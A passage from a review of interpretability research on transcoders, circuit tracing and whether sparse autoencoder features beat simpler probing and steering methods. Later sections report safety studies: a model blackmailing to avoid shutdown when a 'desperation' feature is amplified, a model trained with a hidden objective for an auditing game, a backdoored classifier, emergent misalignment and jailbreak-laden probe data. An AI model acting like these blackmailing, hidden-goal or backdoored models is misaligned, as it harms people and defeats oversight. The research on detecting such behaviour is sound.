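Only zᵢ, the strength of the earlier feature, depends on the text. The dot product comes from the weights and is the same for every input. Riggs wanted something close to this when he imagined writing a feature as 0.5 × acronyms plus 2.3 × open brackets. If the acronym feature has strength 4 and the bracket feature has strength 2, they contribute 2 and 4.6 to the later feature.

Transcoder features were about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. They also tried to explain randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small without reading any text that activated them. One feature's connections led back to an opening bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon. They guessed that it fired on semicolons in academic citations, and confirmed this when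 they read the text that activated it.

Dunefsky and colleagues' larger case study used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next two digits should be above 37. A handful of transcoder features in one MLP recovered most of the model's performance, and matching them took many more neurons. But adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, because it promoted all years equally. The full transcoder did not match the original model's performance either. The researchers note that transcoders lose about as much information as SAEs, that their study covered only a few cases, and that their method takes the attention patterns as given.

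### Tracing circuits in a commercial model

Anthropic extended the idea in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which Hoagy Cunningham, by then at Anthropic, co-authored. In their cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the circuits and helps with a problem Riggs had run into, where tracing backwards often finds the same feature again one layer earlier. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into the first layer. But the original model may really work through such a chain, in which case the simpler circuit is misleading.

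For a given prompt, the method replaces the MLPs with transcoder features, adds error terms to make up the difference from the original MLP outputs, and draws a graph of how the features affect each other and the output. It then prunes the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which loses about 20% of the explanation. Without the error terms, the best replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. This test excluded tokens the original model predicted incorrectly or with very high confidence.

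In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". There is also a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the Jane and Dave swap on a much larger model. However, it swaps groups of features that people had assembled by hand, and replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes took a stronger edit.

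Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

The graphs have a large gap around attention, because they show what information moves between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and has to complete the acronym. The word "National" hardly appears in the explanation, probably because its main effect is on where the model attends.

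Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders did better than neurons on their measures, but wrote that neurons can give useful graphs without the need to train a transcoder. Other researchers can now test such claims more easily because Anthropic has released a library that produces these graphs for popular open-weights models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

### Reading the weights directly

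Transcoders let researchers compute connections between features without running the model on text, but many of those connections are meaningless. Ameisen and colleagues looked at the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, and many led to unrelated features. Because millions of features share one residual stream, two features can have a large connection by chance even if they are never active together. Weighting each connection by how often both features are active together removes much of this interference, but requires running the model on text. Limiting the analysis to features active on simple sums also worked, and most of the remaining connections made sense.

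In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used weights to study ordinary SAE features. They compared each feature's encoder direction with the model's input tokens to see what activates it, and its decoder direction with the output tokens to see what it promotes. In Gemma 2, about a quarter of features promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "cold", "frozen" and "refrigerated". The proportion depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng set partly by inspection, and a feature for a more abstract concept could easily fail to meet them. In Llama 3.1, the proportion rose from almost zero in the early layers to over half in the last.

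Ablation supported these readings. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing a coherent feature changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparison feature did. Liu and Deng also used the weights to find features that affect where the next layer attends. In each test, by the median, ablating the features that affect a token's query changed attention at least 43 times as much as ablating matched features. This begins to fill the gap that circuit tracing leaves, though only from one layer to the next.

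Sharkey, Braun and Lucius Bushnaq, first at Apollo Research and later at Goodfire, have split up the weights instead of the activations. One reason is that activations alone may not reveal which parts a model uses. If an SAE finds a "red square" feature, the model may still process "red" and "square" separately. That matters less for identifying which concepts are present, but a circuit built from the wrong parts can be misleading. Their method, parameter decomposition, writes the weights as a sum of components that are trained to be simple, with only a few needed for each input. A component can span several layers or represent something with several dimensions, such as the circle of weekdays. The first version, in 2025, recovered known mechanisms in toy models.

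Another option is to build models whose weights are easier to read. One way is to set most of the weights to zero, the approach of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Another is to use bilinear layers. An ordinary MLP computes D·ReLU(Lx), where D and L are matrices, so which neurons contribute depends on the input. A bilinear layer computes

D(Lx ⊙ Rx)

where R is a third matrix and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each output is then a fixed weighted sum of products of two inputs, and standard linear algebra can find the input directions that matter most to it. Michael Pearce, Thomas Dooms and colleagues used this to find small language-model circuits from the weights alone. The method does not apply directly to most existing models, but many of them use a layer called SwiGLU, which differs from a bilinear layer by only one extra nonlinear function.

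### Circuits over time, across sizes, and as code

Riggs also suggested using Pythia to follow circuits through training and across model sizes. Curt Tigges and colleagues did this in 2024 with attention heads instead of SAE features, on models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The abilities they studied appeared after similar amounts of training at every size. The heads involved sometimes changed during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. In 2025 Xuyang Ge and colleagues followed features through training using crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several versions of a model. Most features began to form around the same point, and more complex ones came later. Size can also change what a model represents. Lindsey and colleagues found that features shared across languages were more common in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model.

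Turning a model into code has worked for much simpler networks. In 2024 Eric Michaud and colleagues automatically converted small recurrent networks into Python programs that solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. Ameisen and colleagues' study of addition suggests why language models are harder. For 36 + 59, some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku estimate the size of the answer, while others look up that numbers ending in 6 and 9 sum to a number ending in 5. The model combines many such rules of thumb to get the answer. A faithful program would have to include them all, and might be no easier to read than the graph.

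### Riggs's change of direction

In March 2026 Riggs wrote that he did not expect any derivative of SAEs to lead to "ambitious mech interp", the attempt to reverse-engineer models thoroughly. He mentioned the problems of feature splitting, features that span several layers, and features that do not cause anything. He acknowledged that researchers had found many ways to address these problems, but he was more excited about tensor transformers, which use bilinear versions of both the MLP and attention layers.

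His post *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* tests whether such models are good enough to be worth interpreting. Riggs trained four language models with about 500 million parameters each and compared how long they took to reach the same loss. The tensor version needed about 4% more training data. Allowing for differences in speed and size, he estimated that it was between 15% less efficient and 10% more efficient than a standard transformer. The tensor versions did much worse in his earlier runs at the size of GPT-2 small, though he suspected the training settings favoured the standard design.

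In May 2026 Riggs and his collaborators described a way to measure how similarly two tensor networks behave, using only their weights. They tested it on an image classifier they had retrained to label any picture with a black diamond in the corner as a 9. The retraining barely changed the classifier's outputs on normal pictures, but the comparison of weights showed a clear difference. A simpler matrix-by-matrix comparison also detected this change but missed others. The new measure can help locate a difference, but it does not show what effect the difference has.

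Riggs has found tensor transformers hard to reverse-engineer too, even on a single language task and some toy problems. He could not yet interpret one the size of GPT-2 small.

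## Did features beat simpler methods at practical tasks, and why did expectations fall?

SAE features mostly did not beat simpler methods. When researchers had labelled examples of a concept, simple classifiers usually detected it better than SAE features did. Steering a model with features was also much less effective than prompting it for the same thing. These results and the known flaws in SAEs led Google DeepMind to cut back its SAE research in March 2025. SAEs have done better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, and Anthropic still uses them to audit its models.

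### Detecting harmful intent

Riggs had asked whether features for concepts such as deception would generalise better than baselines. Lewis Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this for the concept of harmful intent. They expected features to generalise better because a linear probe can use every direction in an activation, which lets it learn accidental patterns in the training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less able to learn them.

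They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training examples were harmful and harmless requests. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, text meant to get past a model's refusals, which made them harder to spot. Some harmless ones were alarming prompts edited to be innocent, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. Another 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from different datasets, with jailbreaks and edits absent from the probes' training data.

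The measure was AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and about 0.999 out of distribution. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training set. Probes with about 20 features could, and they did almost perfectly on similar prompts, but they transferred less well than the linear probe to out-of-distribution prompts. The gap was fairly small, but Smith and colleagues had predicted that SAE probes would transfer better. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

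Part of the problem is that SAEs lose information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.002 lower than one trained on the real activations on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower out of distribution. The limit on the number of features can't explain this drop, because the probe could use the whole reconstruction.

The test slightly understates what SAEs contributed. In an early version, an SAE feature for question marks separated the classes well because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences, which probably helped the linear probe too.

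### A wider comparison

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. Rajamanoharan and Nanda took part in both this work and DeepMind's, so the two are not fully independent.

Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who has five standard methods and picks one by its score on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the choices and checked whether the test score rose. They chose this design because training many SAE probes and reporting whichever did best on the test set would have favoured SAEs by luck. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly.

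SAEs seemed more likely to help when ordinary probes struggle, so the researchers also tested SAE probes with as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes gave no improvement on average in any of these settings, and they often did worse than plain logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data.

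*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes several early successes that disappeared when Kantamneni and Engels tried harder to find a good baseline. Letting SAE probes use every token in a text, instead of only the last, raised their win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%, but a baseline that could also use every token cut it to 8.7%. SAEs revealed mislabelled sentences in a grammar dataset, but ordinary probes could find these too, with more effort. Newer SAE designs did not do significantly better than older ones.

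### Was this a fair test of SAEs?

Marks, who led the work on sparse feature circuits, objected in the comments under DeepMind's post that even an SAE that split activations perfectly might not produce probes that generalise better. On this view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is more a claim about classifiers than about SAEs.

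Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the labellers'. An SAE that found the model's concept exactly would then do worse than a probe trained on the labels. The commenter thought it would be more damning if SAEs failed to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse.

The DeepMind researchers replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so failing at it counts against SAEs, whatever the cause. Both points seem right. The results are weak evidence about whether SAEs find the concepts a model uses, but a linear probe is the better starting point for anyone who has labelled data and needs a detector.

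Marks thought it fairer to test SAEs on tasks where a person uses the meaning of features to decide which ones to remove, as in the professor and nurse classifier. But deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than expected, and became less confident that the method would work on harder ones.

### Steering

Riggs predicted that steering directions from an SAE would generalise better than directions computed from examples. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing this on two sizes of Gemma 2. They took 500 concepts per layer from descriptions of SAE features, and steered the model while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic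 mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

Prompting averaged 0.894. SAEs averaged 0.165, better than the directions of linear probes, at 0.098, but worse than difference in means, at 0.239. Difference in means computes a direction from contrasting texts and is the kind of method Riggs had in mind. It beat SAEs at all four layers.

Wu and colleagues partly blamed the automatic descriptions of features, which are often shallow. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found another reason in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. A feature that detects a concept may not be able to produce it. Strengthening a feature that fires on the word "primary" did nothing at first and then made the model repeat "school". Strengthening a later-layer feature that promotes "hair" produced a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair. To find features that can produce a concept, they strengthen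 each feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether the words it should promote become more likely.

The table compares scores on Gemma 2 9B. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
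| SAE, rerun with only the best-scoring features | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement over the original SAE scores, but their own rerun already beat those scores before they selected any features. Their selection also drops every concept whose feature scores badly, while the averages for the other methods cover all the concepts. In a test on the smaller Gemma 2 2B, *From Input to Output* (2026) took account of how many concepts remain after selection. Its own selection method beat that of Arad and colleagues by 30.5% and beat using every feature by 23.2%, so the older method did slightly worse than no selection.

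Better labels also help with steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to tags from Stack Exchange posts. For several forums, the 50 best matches steered about as well as LoRA, but prompting was still better. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that adding more of the top-ranked features did not steadily improve results, because some have little effect or a negative one.

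Anthropic has the same difficulty in choosing features. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two transcoder features that both fire on the word "green" and promote green-related words. Suppressing one of them changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red. Suppressing the other did not change this answer, because that feature feeds into features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. Suppressing it did change the answer to a question about the code for green.

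They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar features and asked which one in each group would steer the model. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most activate each feature. Adding the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355. This small preliminary test suggests that labelling features from their most activating texts, the usual method, gives very little information about which ones will steer. Once someone has found the right feature, it can beat difference in means on the concepts it suits.

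### Preference models and preference data

In 2024, Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann followed up on Riggs's RLHF proposal in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on six layers of a 7-billion-parameter preference model and studied the 2,000 pairs of responses with the largest differences in score. They used a gradient estimate to pick out 300 promising features from the 32,000 in a layer, then ablated these one at a time to measure their actual effects.

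The features that lowered the score included ones for "I don't know", repeated text and web addresses. The model gave an irrelevant fact about Paris a higher score than a made-up web address. The score rose when the user thanked the assistant and it replied "No problem!", and when the assistant admitted that it was wrong and the user was right. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, although the answer was no better. Many other features looked more sensible, such as one for staying on topic.

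Riggs and Brinkmann don't say what share of the score their features explain overall. In most of their examples, ablating the relevant features closed only part of the gap between two responses. Removing the top five features for web addresses, for example, did not fully close it. Features for famous names and films also seemed to matter, but Riggs could not write prompts that exploited them.

A commenter asked whether using features beats reading high-scoring responses and guessing what raises their scores, which AI companies already do. Riggs replied that features help to separate effects when an edit changes several things at once. But another commenter counted strings in the training data and found 940 pairs in which "https://" appeared only in the response people rejected, against 199 in which it appeared only in the one they preferred, so a simple count could have exposed the bias against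 web addresses.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues applied SAEs to the preference data instead of the model. They computed text embeddings for both responses in each pair, subtracted one from the other, and trained an SAE on the differences. Each SAE had only 32 features, with about four active per pair. Across seven datasets, these features captured 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing.

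The features also revealed that preferences differ between datasets. On LMArena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, whereas annotators of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data preferred refusals when a request was violent or illegal. Relabelling the harmful LMArena examples raised a reward model's safety score by 37% without reducing its overall performance. This is one of the clearest practical successes for SAEs, though it is a finding about data rather than about the inner workings of a language model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead builds a reward model on a language model's own features, so that people can see which ones raise the score.

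### Models before and after fine-tuning

The list also suggested comparing a model's features before and after RLHF. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024) used probes on the sparse features of fine-tuned models to estimate what feedback each model had learned to predict, and compared this with the real feedback.

Crosscoders can directly compare the original model with its chat version. In 2025 Julian Minder and colleagues found that the L1 penalty can make features appear new in the chat model when the original model also has them. Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK largely fixed this.

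An ordinary SAE can also be enough. In the same year, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used one to study why training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it behave badly in general. They looked for features that became more active after this training and found one for a "toxic persona", which gave them an explanation to test. Strengthening this feature made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained model behave better.

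### Adversarial inputs and anomalies

Another idea on the list was to build attacks by searching over features, and Riggs's prompts for the preference model are a simple case of this. For catching attacks, DeepMind's result favours linear probes, which detected harmful requests behind jailbreaks absent from their training data. But linear probes need labelled examples of harm, and an anomaly detector should flag strange inputs without them, so comparing sets of active features could still be useful there. The main worry is that an anomaly detector has to work on unfamiliar prompts, where DeepMind's SAEs lost far more useful information than on familiar ones.

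### Why DeepMind changed course

Smith and colleagues said that their probing result would not have been enough on its own, and also pointed to negative results on other probing tasks, steering, and making models forget dangerous knowledge. SAEs also had problems such as missing features and feature absorption. The few successes against proper baselines were mostly in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions in code. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat the baselines.

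The team put basic research on SAEs aside for the time being but kept them as a tool, and expected them to remain useful for investigating mysterious behaviour. They thought the field had invested too much in SAEs, not that everyone should stop working on them. Marks accepted much of the evidence but interpreted some of it differently. In Marks's view, when a method unrelated to interpretability beats an SAE, that is a reason to expect less from interpretability in general, not only from SAEs.

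In December 2025 Nanda and the DeepMind team set out a broader approach called "pragmatic" interpretability. They would start from problems that matter for safety, try simple methods first, and measure progress on tasks where results can be checked. That month Google DeepMind also released a large new set of SAEs and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models, so it had not abandoned the method.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

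Most of the negative results concern known concepts. A researcher who can already describe harmful intent can collect examples of it and train a probe on them. In 2025 Kenny Peng, Movva and colleagues argued that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. The use of SAEs on preference data fits this view, since researchers did not have to guess in advance that LMArena voters dislike refusals.

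One member of the DeepMind team compared SAEs to clustering, which can suggest useful groupings that need not be the true ones. But SAEs used for discovery should also be compared with simpler methods. In an auditing game at Anthropic, investigators looked for a hidden objective that Marks and colleagues had trained into a model. SAEs helped, but so did searching the training data by meaning, which needs no access to the model's internals.

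Marks attributes only about 35% of the value of interpretability to discovering unexpected problems, and more of it to cases where people know what they are worried about but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, a model that gives the answer it believes and one that gives the answer its user expects may behave identically on all the available data. Another commenter doubted that this would happen often in practice if people put enough effort into creating the right data.

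Anthropic's use of SAEs combines both purposes. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call them "a valuable tool" for studying safety-related behaviour. Researchers start with transcripts in which a model does something worrying and look at which features are active, such as ones for distress or for noticing that it is being tested. They can then use those features to monitor other transcripts or to trace circuits. Goel and colleagues describe a test in which an assistant about to be shut down can blackmail someone. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses, but strengthening one "desperation" feature made it blackmail, while similar features had no effect.

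The method is laborious because each token has its own active features, many of them about grammar or particular words. If 50 features are active per token, a reply of 1,000 tokens gives 50,000 activations to read. Der and colleagues trained an SAE on activations averaged over each conversational turn, which would leave only 50. When a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9, the ordinary SAE's top features were about numbers and arithmetic, while the new SAE's top feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A judge model chose the turn-level features as the better description 77% of the time, but they were less reliable for picking out the right turn from ten, at 74% against 95% for the ordinary SAE's features.

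### Explanations in plain text

Natural language autoencoders now do part of this work without a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, including Marks, introduced them at Anthropic in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. An SAE also rebuilds activations, but from a list of feature strengths, and people then have to label the features.

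The descriptions start out uninformative and improve with training. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with this tool did better than baselines and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. That matters because searching the training data had been a strong alternative to SAEs in the auditing game.

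Text is easier to read than thousands of feature activations, but it doesn't provide a fixed list of features to monitor or connect into circuits. Training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, even if they are false, so a convincing explanation can be wrong.
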